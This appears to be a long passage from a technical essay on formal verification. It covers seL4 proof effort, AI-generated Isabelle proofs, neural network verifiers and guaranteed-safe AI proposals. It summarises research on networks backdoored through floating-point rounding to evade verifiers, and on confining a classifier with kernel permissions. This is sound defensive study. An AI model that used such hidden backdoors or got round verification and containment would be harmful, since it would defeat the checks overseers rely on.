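Critics can also object that software faults are correlated between copies. Suppose 1,000 weapons run the same program. If each weapon independently has a 1 per cent chance of a manufacturing defect, about ten will have one, and inspecting a sample may reveal the problem. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the program rests on a false assumption, the expected number of faulty weapons is also ten, but either none is faulty or all 1,000 are. Comparing copies of the program would not reveal the fault, because they are identical.

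Copies of a mechanical device can share a design fault too. If the designer specifies an alloy with the wrong melting point, every weak link made from it has the same fault. Littlewood and Strigini reject "build it in hardware instead" as a general solution, because a complicated device can have design faults whatever it is made of. They concede that building in hardware may discourage complexity. The strong link benefits because its few steel parts leave less room for a design error than even a short program and its processor.

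A program can have a failure probability, despite the related objection that probability suits only parts that wear out because a program is either right or wrong. Butler and Finelli agree that software reliability is "meaningless" in this sense, but a program's inputs vary, so a permanent fault can still cause failures at a measurable rate. Every copy of the original interlock always has the same fault, yet most late turns of the second key do not trigger it.

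A 1 per cent chance of imperfection is harder to interpret for one particular program. Littlewood and Rushby suggest imagining all the programs that the same development process might have produced, and taking the fraction that are imperfect. In practice the figure expresses how strongly an assessor believes that the program is imperfect. Much of the physical claim also expresses an assessor's belief, because nobody has a random sample of all possible plane crashes.

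The permanence of a program is also an advantage, because a correct program doesn't degrade the way a spring can corrode. Littlewood and Rushby cite a further result by Littlewood and Povyakalo that the longer a program runs without failure, the more an assessor should believe that it is perfect, and not merely that its failure probability is very small.

### What standards and regulators accept

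None of these works identifies a standard or regulator that converts a proof into a failure probability. seL4's *Verification* page claims that the kernel's proofs go beyond what DO-178C and two other certification schemes require of software development at their strictest levels, but does not express this as a number. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical software testing for its most demanding safety level but concedes that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way.

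British assessors often refuse to accept any failure probability below a set limit. Littlewood and Rushby report that this limit is usually between one in ten thousand and one in 100,000 for any system, and that guidance for civil nuclear plants recommends one in 100,000 for failures with a common cause. The limit exists because assessors will always have some doubt about the requirements and other high-level matters. An assessor who applied such a limit to a nuclear weapon would reject Walske's figure of one in a million whether it was claimed for a steel switch or a program.

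### The two claims compared

The table compares a small, formally verified program running on an undamaged processor with the strong links, weak links and barriers in a weapon.

| | Small program with a proof | Physical safety mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| What is covered | every input and state in the model | normal use and any credible accident |
| What is assumed | the specification is adequate; the processor and unproved code behave as modelled | parts match the design; the weak link fails first; subsystems fail independently |
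| Where the number comes from | a judged chance that an assumption is false, combined with test results | a judged figure for each subsystem, based on tests and margins, multiplied together |
| How a failure would show | perhaps not until a rare input arrives, and then in any copy that receives it | a bad batch in sample tests; a design error perhaps only in an accident |

Both numbers depend on judgement, but engineers can measure a weak link's margin by testing it to failure. They have no equivalent way to measure how close an assumption about a processor is to being false.

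With Littlewood and Rushby's method, an engineer could reasonably defend a failure probability of about one in 50,000 for an interlock that paired a small proved program with a conventional one. Nobody has yet defended one in a billion for any program with an argument as checkable as the one for a strong link. Premise 4 is therefore right about the current evidence. But that evidence mainly lacks a record of how often the assumptions behind proofs turn out to be false, which engineers could build by putting more small verified programs into service.

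## Why proof effort limits the size of verified software

Every fully verified program described so far is small, mainly because proving a program correct takes so much work. That work grows faster than the program, so an expert team that can verify a kernel may find a complete operating system far too much work.

### What seL4's figures count

People often summarise the effort of verifying seL4 as 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for about 8,700 lines of C. Heiser, writing as microkerneldude in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), objects that these totals include reusable libraries and automatically generated proofs. The table separates the figures, which come from Klein and colleagues, Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* and Heiser's March 2026 overview.

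| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 8,700 lines of C | the whole kernel in 2009; the proof covered 7,500 |
| 165,000 lines of proof | the two refinement steps, 110,000 for the first and 55,000 for the second |
| 200,000 lines of proof | the same, plus frameworks, libraries and generated proofs |
| 11 person-years | proof work specific to seL4 |
| 20 person-years | the same, plus about 9 on reusable tools and libraries |
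| 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code | the kernel in 2026 |
| over a million lines of proof | all the seL4 proofs in 2026 |

The kernel grew by less than half between 2009 and 2026, so most of the new proof presumably covers added properties, such as confidentiality, and other types of processor.

Writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, including the Haskell prototype, so the seL4-specific proof took five times as much effort as the code. Klein and colleagues expected that a team using their methods and tools could prove a similar kernel in 6 person-years. Adding 2 person-years for the code would bring the total to twice what a standard cost model predicts for an ordinary kernel of that size. They also mention an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 a line for software certified to a high security level, which would come to $87 million for seL4. At this scale, a proof takes a lot of effort but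 compares well with other routes to high assurance.

### Why a small change can cost a person-year

The first refinement step, from the abstract specification to the executable one, took 8 of the 11 person-years, and most of that went into invariants. Every operation has to preserve every invariant, so a program with 100 operations and 20 invariants has 2,000 facts to prove. If the program doubles in size and both numbers double, there are 8,000. Tools prove many of them automatically, but the number left for people also grows.

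A team at the University of California, Los Angeles had the same difficulty in the 1970s with a secure version of Unix. After five person-years, it had finished 90 per cent of the specification but only 20 per cent of the proofs. It also concluded that invariants accounted for most of the work.

Shared data also makes a proof expensive to maintain. Klein and colleagues recorded what it cost to repair the proof after four kinds of change:

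| Change | Size of the change | Cost of repairing the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Local optimisation | small | low, roughly in proportion to the change |
| A system call that combines existing ones | one day to design and write | under a person-week |
| Interrupts, Arm page tables and address spaces | 12% of the Haskell code modified, another 37% added | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Reply capabilities | under 5% of the code | about 1 person-year |

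A reply capability is a single-use token that lets a program answer whoever called it. The kernel creates one while delivering a message and deletes it after use. Before reply capabilities were added, the kernel created and deleted capabilities only under tight restrictions, because both operations are safe only if many conditions hold. The team had to prove those conditions at many new points in the code, and some turned out to be false. It had to handle special cases or change existing invariants, then prove the changed invariants again for the whole kernel. This took 17 per cent as much effort as the original proof. The 685 breakages in Sison's time-protection work had a similar cause.

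### How effort grows with the specification

In *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification* (2015), Matichuk, Murray and colleagues looked for a way to predict the size of a proof before anyone writes it. They measured 15,018 lemmas, the intermediate theorems of a proof, from four parts of the seL4 verification and two other large Isabelle projects. Proof size grew roughly with the square of the size of the statement being proved. They had earlier found that effort rises in proportion to proof size, so effort should also grow with the square of statement size.

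Matichuk (2018) explains in *Automation for Proof Engineering* that the size of a statement is the number of separate definitions needed, directly or indirectly, to write it. The size of a proof is the number of lines needed to state and prove the lemma and every lemma from the same project that it relies on.

Counting every definition can make a statement look harder to prove than it is. The statement "C or not C" has a size of 305 if C needs 303 definitions, but its proof is one line of logic that would work for any C. Matichuk therefore also used an idealised size, which leaves out definitions the proof never uses. The table gives each fitted curve's R², the share of the variation in proof size that the curve accounts for, with 1 being a perfect fit.

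| Project | Lemmas | R², all definitions | R², definitions used |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 invariants | 2,790 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| seL4 refinement | 4,143 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| seL4 integrity | 724 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| seL4 confidentiality | 1,665 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| JinjaThreads, a model of a Java-like language | 5,215 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| A solver for logic problems | 481 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

On the best-fitting curve, a statement that uses 475 definitions needs about 7,800 lines of proof, and one that uses 950 needs about 35,000, or 4.5 times as many.

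The idealised size fits better, but it cannot be used as a forecast because nobody can calculate it until the proof is finished. Until then, a project manager has only the first measure, which was almost useless for the confidentiality proof. The lemmas are also not independent observations, because the size of a large proof includes the smaller proofs beneath it. The study compared lemmas within projects, so applying its result to a program ten times the size of seL4 is an extrapolation.

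Matichuk allows for exceptions. A program's correctness could depend on Fermat's Last Theorem, which takes one line to state but went unproved for more than 350 years. At the other extreme, a program with 100,000 complicated lines is trivial to verify if it returns before running any of them. He expects few real programs to be like either. In most, verification means checking each desired property against every part of the program.

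Comparing systems gives the quadratic rule some support. Heiser's post puts the specification of SeKVM, a verified hypervisor, at 1,700 lines, against 4,900 for seL4. Scaling seL4's 165,000 lines of proof by the square of that ratio predicts about 20,000 lines for SeKVM, while scaling in direct proportion predicts 57,000. SeKVM actually has 24,000. CertiKOS fits neither rule. Its specification is only 1,400 lines, but it has 95,000 lines of proof, perhaps partly because it covers several processor cores.

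The post also explains why the size of the specification matters more than the size of the code. Suppose a function is meant to sort a list of numbers. If the specification requires only a sorted list of the right length, a function that always returns 0, 1, 2 and so on satisfies it. If the specification also requires every number returned to occur in the input, a function that turns 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1 still satisfies it. A full specification must require each number to occur as often in the output as in the input. The code can stay the same, but the proof gets harder with each added condition.

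### Splitting a program into parts

If effort grows with the square of the specification's size, proving a system with a specification ten times the size of seL4's would take a hundred times the effort, or 1,100 person-years instead of 11. Heiser estimates that mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code, about a thousand times as many as a typical microkernel. If the specification grew in proportion, the proof would take 11 million person-years.

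Dividing the program into independent parts reduces the cost. Let S be the size of the specification and k the number of equal parts. Each part has a specification of size S/k, so its proof costs (S/k)² in suitable units, and all k parts together cost:

k × (S/k)² = S²/k

Ten equal parts would therefore bring 1,100 person-years down to 110.

Heiser calls this saving "highly optimistic". Real parts are unequal. If one contains 90 per cent of the specification and the other 10 per cent, the total proof effort falls only to 0.9² + 0.1², or 82 per cent of the original, instead of half. The parts also need specifications of how they interact, which the undivided program did not need. If these make each part's specification 30 per cent longer, each proof takes 1.3², or about 1.7, times as much effort. Somebody then has to prove that the parts together do what the whole system should. The attack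 on Wi-Fi exploited a gap between two proofs that nobody had combined in this way.

A minimal kernel is hard to split further because its designers have already moved everything that can run separately into ordinary programs. What remains is mostly functions that depend on each other. Heiser says that every supposedly similar but more modular system he has seen gives up some generality or performance, so he doubts that anyone will soon verify a comparable kernel with much less effort.

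### Small components on a verified kernel

seL4's isolation lets engineers verify the programs outside the kernel one at a time, which makes a large difference to the cost. Suppose a system has 100 components, each with a specification a tenth the size of the kernel's. By the quadratic rule, each proof would cost a hundredth of the kernel's, or about six person-weeks, and all 100 would take 11 person-years. As a single program with the same total specification, they would take 1,100.

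Simple components help too. A second-year student wrote a LionsOS driver for one Ethernet controller in 569 lines, while the Linux driver has 4,775. LionsOS keeps its drivers short by leaving other tasks, such as sharing a device between programs, to separate components.

Engineers are now verifying components like these. According to the seL4 Foundation's abstracts for its September 2026 summit, Galois, a US company, verified an existing Ethernet driver written in C for a deployed system. Galois used CN, a tool for proving properties of C functions, and also had to model the Ethernet device from its datasheet and write minimal specifications for the kernel calls that the driver uses. Heiser's group is developing Pancake, a language for drivers, and translates Pancake programs into a form that automatic provers can handle.

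These cases are consistent with the quadratic rule because they keep each specification small. Some of the remaining work depends little on the driver's length. Liam Murphy, a researcher in Heiser's group, warns in the same abstracts that device datasheets are often wrong or incomplete. His group instead extracts the specification from the circuit design of an open-source chip, which is not an option for most commercial hardware.

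Code that shares memory in complicated ways is hard to prove correct, even when it does one job. Another summit talk described a proof of a C implementation of UDP, a basic network protocol. Such code makes many small changes to memory through pointers whose ranges overlap, in order to run faster. The researchers had to analyse the overlaps by hand and rewrite parts of the code to simplify the proof.

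### Proofs written by AI

Language models might reduce the work of writing the proof itself. A model can generate a proof of a lemma and Isabelle can check it, so nobody has to trust the model as long as it cannot change the lemma's statement or add assumptions.

Several groups have tested models on lemmas from seL4 and the verified file system FSCQ. The table includes earlier results that the two 2026 papers report.

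| Test | Method | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| FSCQ | general models, including GPT-4o | 38% |
| 340 selected seL4 theorems (Selene) | GPT-4 | 27% at best |
| 1,077 seL4 theorems (FVEL) | small models trained on seL4 proofs | 8% |
| 660 seL4 theorems, from all ten categories of its proofs | AutoReal, February 2026 | 52% |
| the FVEL benchmark for seL4 | search guided by a small model, March 2026 | up to 78% |

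Selene used relatively easy theorems, with proofs of one to five lines, and nearly 40 per cent needed only one line. FVEL was harder because it drew on all the theorems in the seL4 proofs. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested their AutoReal system on a less selective set of theorems than Selene's. They trained a model with about 7 billion parameters on some 200,000 proof steps, each with an explanation, and supplied it with the relevant definitions and lemmas. The model wrote each complete proof in one attempt, and the proof counted only if Isabelle accepted it without a "sorry" placeholder. The model is small enough to run on an organisation's own computers, which matters for secret work.

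He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, build each proof one step at a time:

1. A small model reads what remains to be proved and suggests several next steps.
2. Isabelle tries each one, and the program repairs failed steps by substituting other lemmas or proof commands.
3. Two automatic tools look for counterexamples, so that the search can abandon goals that are false.
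4. The program ranks the remaining goals and continues from the most promising.
5. If the search still fails, an automatic prover called Sledgehammer tries to finish the proof.

The main example in He and colleagues' paper is a theorem stating that swapping two capabilities leaves no dangling pointers in the kernel. The human proof has three steps. Two general models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, both failed to prove the theorem, partly because they cited lemmas that do not exist. Those models date from late 2025, so their failure is weak evidence about current models.

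A high success rate on individual lemmas does not mean a model can verify a kernel. If a result needed ten lemmas and a model had an independent 78 per cent chance of proving each, it would prove all ten only about 8 per cent of the time, and people would have to prove the lemmas it missed. Each test also starts from a theorem that experts have already stated and a library of lemmas they have built. The seL4 proofs have been public since 2014, so a model's original training data may include some of the answers, even when researchers exclude them from later training. *PROMISE* (2026), which presents another proof-writing system and tests it on 223 seL4 theorems, adds that generated proofs must remain valid as the code around them changes.

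He and colleagues report that experts working with their system spent 71 per cent less effort on writing proofs. With that saving, the same experts could do 3.5 times as much proof work, but under the quadratic rule this is enough for a specification only about 1.9 times as large. To verify one ten times as large with the same experts, machines would have to do more than 99 per cent of the work.

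Machines may well make it possible to verify larger software, because a person doesn't have to write the proof. A hundred times as much computing is far easier to buy than a hundred times as many experts. Machines could also propose the invariants, since a wrong one cannot make a false theorem pass the proof checker. In the 2025 post, Heiser gave automatic provers a "snowball's chance in hell" of verifying anything as complex as seL4 soon. He was writing about tools that take over the whole proof search, which is a different approach from having a language model write Isabelle proofs.

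### Costs that remain

Even if proofs take less effort, people still have to decide what a program should do. The abstract specification of seL4 took about four person-months to write, a small fraction of the total effort. But people have to read a specification to judge whether it is right, and one ten times as long as seL4's would have 49,000 lines. Models can help by drafting the text or looking for omissions.

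A proof's assumptions also need checking, whether a person or a machine wrote the proof. If the processor handles a cache instruction differently from what the proof assumes, the proof's conclusions may not hold. At the 2026 summit, John Hatcliff of Kansas State University described a system in which AI agents write models, component code and proofs for programs that run on seL4. People still take part in design, in choosing and validating the properties to prove, and in audits.

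Speakers at the seL4 Summit (2026) had differing views on what holds formal verification back. According to the summit's schedule, David Hardin of Collins Aerospace argued that AI is rapidly lowering the barriers to using formal tools. Anjana Rajan, a former White House official for technology security, warned that a system can remain unpredictable even if each component behaves as proven. They can both be right, because Hardin was talking about the effort of using the tools and Rajan about how the components fit together.

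Proof effort is therefore the main limit on the size of verified software when people can write down what the software should do. Verifying small controllers and drivers is already practical. A kernel is worth the effort because many products can reuse it, as Heiser argues for seL4. Verifying a conventional operating system was far beyond the methods of 2009, but it may become feasible if developers divide the system into isolated parts and machines write most of the proofs. Reducing proof effort will not help if nobody can say precisely what a program should do, because there is then no theorem to prove.

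## Why the method does not carry over to learned models

A learned model is a system, usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on numbers fitted to data instead of rules that somebody wrote. Two independent obstacles stand in the way of proving one correct. The first, and the one people often cite, is size, because proof effort grows faster than the system being proved. The second is that many learned models lack a specification, which faster computers will not supply.

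### A provable program and its fitted numbers

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and one further number, and applies a fixed function to the total. This function is often relu, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The weights and the added numbers are the network's *parameters*. Training adjusts them until the network's outputs on a set of examples are close to the outputs people want.

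The program that runs a neural network can be short, because it repeats a few simple operations: multiplication, addition and comparison. A team using seL4's methods could write the specification "the output is what this formula gives for these parameters" and prove that the C code refines it. The theorem would rule out crashes and buffer overflows. It would apply equally to a network that recognises tumours and to one with randomly generated parameters, since the same program can run both.

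The behaviour that users care about comes from a learned model's parameters. In seL4, an engineer can trace the reason for a line of C to the executable specification, and then to the abstract one. A parameter might be 0.0317 because that value, in combination with all the others, reduced the error on the training examples. Someone could prove the training program correct, but that would establish only that it adjusted the parameters as its designers intended, and there would still be no written design for the parameters to refine.

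Researchers therefore treat the trained network as a finished object. They state a property of its inputs and outputs, and a program called a network verifier tries to prove the property or find a counterexample. This is more like model checking than the seL4 proof.

### How a network verifier works

The usual property is *local robustness*, which means that a network gives the same answer for every input in a small region around a chosen one. For an image, the region might contain every version in which no pixel changes by more than a set amount. The region contains far too many images to test, so the verifier works with ranges:

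1. It starts with the range of values that each input can take.
2. It calculates a range for each unit in the first layer, then for each unit in the next, and so on to the output.
3. If every output in the final range satisfies the property, the proof is complete.
4. If not, the verifier calculates tighter ranges or divides the problem into cases.

The last step is necessary because ranges do not record how the units' values depend on each other. For example, a network that computes relu(x) − relu(x) for x between −1 and 1 always outputs 0. But each relu has a range of 0 to 1, so a verifier that tracks only ranges must allow for cases where one is 0 and the other is 1, and it computes an output range of −1 to 1. If the property requires the output to stay below 0.1, the proof fails even though the property is true.

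Most leading verifiers improve on this by enclosing relu between two straight lines. For x between −1 and 1, relu(x) lies between x/2 and (x + 1)/2. These lines are 1/2 apart, so the difference between two copies of relu(x) is between −1/2 and 1/2. This range is half as wide as before but still too wide to prove the property.

Splitting the problem into cases gives the exact answer. If x is positive, both units are on and the output is x − x, or 0. If x is negative or zero, both are off and the output is 0 − 0, which is also 0. Within each case the network is an ordinary linear formula, which standard methods handle well.

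A verifier has to consider a unit both on and off only if the unit's total can be either positive or negative within the input region. A unit whose total always lies between 2 and 3, for example, is certain to be on. But n undecided units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, so 300 of them could have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A wider input region usually leaves more units undecided, so verifiers work best on small regions.

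*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that deciding even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it. But no known method quickly finds a counterexample, or rules one out, for every network, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

Verifying a neural network can be as hard as solving a logic puzzle, because the puzzle can be encoded as a network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark of 100 such networks. Each input stands for a true-or-false variable, and the outputs reach certain values only if the inputs solve the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every network could quickly solve every puzzle of this kind, which would settle P versus NP, one of the best-known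 open problems in computing. Four of the tools in the competition solved all 100, so a problem that is intractable in the worst case can still be manageable in many actual cases.

Katz and colleagues relied on the same distinction. Their algorithm, Reluplex, splits a unit into cases only when it has to, and in their experiments it could ignore many units. They applied it to 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLU units, while earlier specialised tools had handled networks with only 10 or 20. They proved, for example, that a network always reports "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away.

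### What verifiers can prove in 2026

In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 questions about those networks within the limit of 116 seconds per question, although some had originally taken days. The table gives results from the report by Ladner and colleagues for the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, on these and other networks.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
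| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | ten rules about the advice given in stated situations | 139 proved, 47 refuted |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | same answer after changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 of 18 proved |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | same answer after every colour value changes by up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 proved |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | same answer after small changes to the image | none proved, 36 of 45 refuted |
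| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | the certificate is valid in every state | 6 proved, 6 refuted |

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is about 2,000 times as large as the transformers, yet the winner proved every property of it. Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than relu. The benchmark's designers had already simplified the two transformers and cut them to two or three layers. They also removed the images that a basic method could verify easily, so 123 out of 200 understates what the tools can do.

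Some of the proved regions are very small. One benchmark concerns a robot's camera that moves by a hundredth of a millimetre. Training a network to be easy to verify allows larger regions but lowers its accuracy. One classifier trained against changes of 2/255 recognised 84 per cent of test images correctly, and could be proved both correct and robust on 66 per cent. For changes of 8/255, the figures for a network of the same design were 57 and 35 per cent.

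The verifiers sometimes make mistakes. The organisers award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for an incorrect one, but eight of the 13 tools still gave at least one answer that counted as incorrect. The winner's one mistake came on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. A tool called ACT answered "proved" for all 200 transformer properties, but the designers had filtered out the cases with known counterexamples, so a tool that always gave that answer would have scored just as well.

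Isabelle checks every step of the seL4 proof, whereas the competition accepts a network verifier's answer of "proved" without checking a proof. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check. Such proofs may become more necessary as AI systems write more of the verifiers. Claude Code, an AI programming tool, wrote the second-placed entry in about two months. The organisers counted none of its answers as incorrect, but this is evidence from testing, not a proof that the verifier is correct.

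### Proofs about arithmetic that the computer does not do

Most network verifiers prove properties of an ideal network that calculates with exact real numbers, but computers round. In exact arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 1 regardless of the order of the steps. A computer using standard 64-bit floating-point numbers gets 0 if it works from left to right, because it can't store 2⁵³ + 1 exactly. It gets 1 if it subtracts before it adds.

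Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used sums like this to hide faults from verifiers. They took a network that recognises handwritten digits and added units that detect how the computer is doing the arithmetic. One version classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent in 32-bit. Another ran on a graphics processor with a common software library. Because the batch size changed the order of the additions, this version classified 98.11 per cent of images correctly in batches of ten and 0.11 per cent one at a time.

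The verifiers detected some of these backdoors, but every verifier the researchers tested missed the one that depended on precision and another that depended on an unusual order of addition. However, that order did not occur in any of the eight environments they tried.

An attacker has to build such a network on purpose. In an ordinary one, rounding usually changes the outputs very slightly, which matters only for inputs near the boundary between two answers. But the gap between exact and rounded arithmetic is like the one between the two-key interlock's unlimited clock and its 16-bit counter. The refinement proof compared the clock with the counter, while a network verifier that reasons only about exact numbers doesn't compare exact arithmetic with rounded arithmetic.

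Szász and colleagues expect a solution to require strong assumptions about the computer, such as fixed precision and a fixed order of operations. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, in which the rounding error has a known limit. Designers of a small controller could accept these restrictions more easily than operators of a data centre. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) is one later attempt to address the problem.

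### A prover of unlimited speed

Suppose a satellite watches for missile launches with an infrared camera, and a neural network classifies each sequence of images as showing a launch or not. Suppose also that a prover can instantly answer any precise question about any network, so the network's size is no longer an obstacle to verification.

The engineers want to know whether the network raises the alarm for every launch and for nothing else. To ask the prover, they must define "launch" in terms of brightness values, because those are all the network receives. They could try several definitions:

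- *A set of labelled recordings.* The prover can confirm that the network labels them correctly, but so can anyone who runs the network on them.
- *Small regions around the recordings.* This is local robustness. It leaves out any launch that looks different from those already recorded.
- *The output of a simulator.* The theorem then covers whatever the simulator's authors thought of. The designers of the Thule radar would have left out the moon.
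- *The judgement of another network.* The proof would establish that two networks agree, and the engineers would have the same question about the other one.

People train networks largely for tasks where nobody can write an exact rule. If engineers could write one, they could program it directly. A correct rule may not even exist, because a missile and a rocket carrying a satellite can produce the same images, and the right answer then depends on facts that are not in the data.

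One language benchmark in the competition has the same difficulty. Its networks have about 4,000 parameters and classify sentences, for example to recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. Sentences with the same meaning should get the same answer, but nobody has a mathematical definition of "same meaning". The designers generated variants of each sentence and used a language model to convert them into points in a 30-dimensional space. They required the network to give the same answer throughout the smallest box containing those points.

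The winning tool settled all 1,080 cases, proving 418 and refuting 662, so the doubt is about whether its users chose the right properties to check. A new paraphrase may still fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence. The verification also doesn't cover the much larger language model that produces the points.

### A detector with five parameters

A very small learned model can have the same problem. Suppose the engineers replace their network with a detector that takes four measurements of a bright source: its brightness B on a scale from 0 to 10, its duration D in minutes, its speed V in kilometres per second and its height H in hundreds of kilometres. The detector raises the alarm if

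B + 2D + 3V + H ≥ 20

The four weights and the threshold are its only parameters. The engineers fitted them to recordings of rocket launches, lightning and sunlight glinting off clouds. A rocket with B = 7, D = 3, V = 3 and H = 1 scores 23 and raises the alarm. A lightning flash with a brightness of 9 lasts almost no time and scores about 9.

The engineers can verify this detector's code down to the machine instructions and describe exactly which measurements raise the alarm. They can easily prove that any source lasting at least ten minutes raises it, because 2D alone reaches 20 and the other terms cannot be negative. Large forest fires last for hours, so the detector reports every one of them as a missile launch.

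The fitting process did not penalise this, because launches do last longer than lightning and the recordings contained no fires. The theorem describes the fault precisely, but an engineer has to know about forest fires to recognise it as a fault. Adding a limit on duration would fix it, but the model would still mistake the satellite launcher for a missile.

In the collision-avoidance networks, by contrast, each input is a physical quantity, such as the speed of the other aircraft. An engineer can therefore define "far away" in terms of the inputs and state what the network should advise in that case. These networks have some useful specifications despite having thousands of parameters, while no specification captures the purpose of the five-parameter missile detector.

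### The case for guaranteed safety

Some researchers think people can write specifications for far more capable systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) propose a family of approaches with three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof people can check. They argue that AI systems may soon be at least as safety-critical as infrastructure that already has to meet strict standards. They would make developers responsible for demonstrating the safety of systems above some level of risk or capability, much as the Walske criteria do for designers of nuclear weapons.

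Their approach can handle the problem of defining a launch, because a specification of acceptable effects need not define what the network has to recognise. For example, the rule "No launch order leaves this building unless two officers have turned their keys" refers only to keys and orders. A developer can also leave the network unverified and check each output, as Isabelle does with a language model's proofs. Checking outputs works wherever people can write down a test for a good one, which they can do for many programs, plans and designs, but not for the judgement that a particular patch of light is a missile.

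Gödel's completeness theorem states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Proponents sometimes cite it to argue that if a system is really safe, a proof of its safety exists. This is correct only after somebody has written the axioms and defined "safe", and the theorem sets no limit on the length of the proof.

Critics attack the world model most. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having a complete set of symbolic rules. He thinks that even with such rules, engineers would rarely have accurate enough data about the starting conditions to derive strong guarantees. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, objects similarly to proposals that depend on predicting biological effects, which he says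 would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

Dickson's objection is strong against broad promises, such as that an AI system will never cause harm, but it goes too far if it rules out every guarantee about the physical world. Donnell's case for the weak link relies on a melting point and an argument that little else matters, rather than on a complete model of the physics. Engineers can support a narrow claim with a small model if they can defend what they leave out.

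Steve Omohundro, an advocate of provably safe AI, replied to Dickson in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He accepted most of the specific points but drew a different conclusion, because he expects much more powerful adversaries within a decade and AI systems that are much better at mathematics. Stronger adversaries make guarantees more valuable but no easier to obtain. Better mathematics would make proofs easier to produce and could help people draft world models, but people would still have to check those models against observations.

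The two sides also disagree about whether systems with guarantees could remain competitive with systems that lack them. Dalrymple and colleagues think they could. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* welcomes formally verified software but thinks using it in place of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. The published results do not settle this, because they concern systems much smaller than the ones in dispute.

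One approach is to recover the missing design from the network. *Provably Safe AI*, another FAR.AI talk, describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated system analyzed the network and wrote a Python program that did the same job. The researchers then used Dafny, a language with built-in verification, to prove that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly, including numbers outside the training set.

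The result is useful because users can run the proved program and discard the network. But everyone agrees on what addition is, so the researchers had a specification from the start. A program extracted from the missile classifier might be much easier to read, and a reader might notice how it treats forest fires. Nobody could prove that it recognises launches, though, because there is no formal specification of what counts as a launch.

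The speaker also proposes making it illegal to build artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them. The comparison supports requiring numbers more than requiring proofs, because the numbers for drugs come from clinical trials.

Controllers for machines come closest to the full three-part scheme. In the competition's certificate benchmark, each problem includes a model of how a machine moves, a rule about which states are unsafe, and a network that marks out a set of safe states. The verifier must prove that the marked set contains no unsafe state and that the controller keeps the machine inside it. The proof covers every state in the model, not just small regions around examples. Three tools, including the winner, settled all 12 problems.

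The machines have only two to six variables, such as position and speed. In a related benchmark on the stability of a simulated quadcopter, the model of its motion is itself a small neural network trained to approximate the real equations. A proof about the controller applies to the real quadcopter only to the extent that this approximation is accurate. Engineers can measure the error in flight for a simple machine, but no comparable test exists for a model of everything that a general-purpose AI system might affect.

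### A verified kernel around a classifier

A kernel such as seL4 can limit what a learned model does without anyone verifying the model. Suppose an early-warning station runs its missile classifier on seL4 alongside three other programs, with these permissions:

| Program | May read | May write |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor driver | infrared camera | image buffer |
| Classifier | image buffer | advice buffer |
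| Display program | advice buffer | operator's screen |
| Command program | operator's console | command channel |

The classifier has no capability for the command channel. If the configuration matches the table and the proof's assumptions hold, seL4's security theorems guarantee that the classifier can neither write to that channel nor obtain permission to do so. The theorems cover any user program, so the guarantee holds regardless of how many parameters the classifier has or what their values are, even if an attacker chose them.

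The assumptions are harder to meet for a neural network than for the Linux partition in the HACMS helicopter. Large networks usually run on graphics processors, which access memory directly and so need an IOMMU to restrict them. Networks also benefit from many processor cores, while seL4's proofs cover only one. The designers could avoid both problems by running the classifier on a separate computer with a single narrow connection to the machine that runs seL4.

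The designers could then verify a small program that checks what arrives over that connection. It might accept only the codes for "launch", "no launch" and "unsure", limit how often they arrive, and discard everything else. This would keep a faulty classifier from crashing the display or flooding it with messages. The designers could also prove that the screen never shows "confirmed" unless a radar system has reported a launch too. This requirement would reduce false alarms, except those from events that confuse both sensors.

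The kernel's enforcement does not make the classifier's advice correct. Suppose the classifier mistakes a forest fire for a launch and writes "launch" to the advice buffer, as its permissions allow. The checking program accepts the code, the display program shows it, and the operator sends a warning through the command channel. Every program has stayed within its authority, and seL4 has enforced the table exactly. seL4 would also reliably deliver "no launch" if the classifier missed a real launch.

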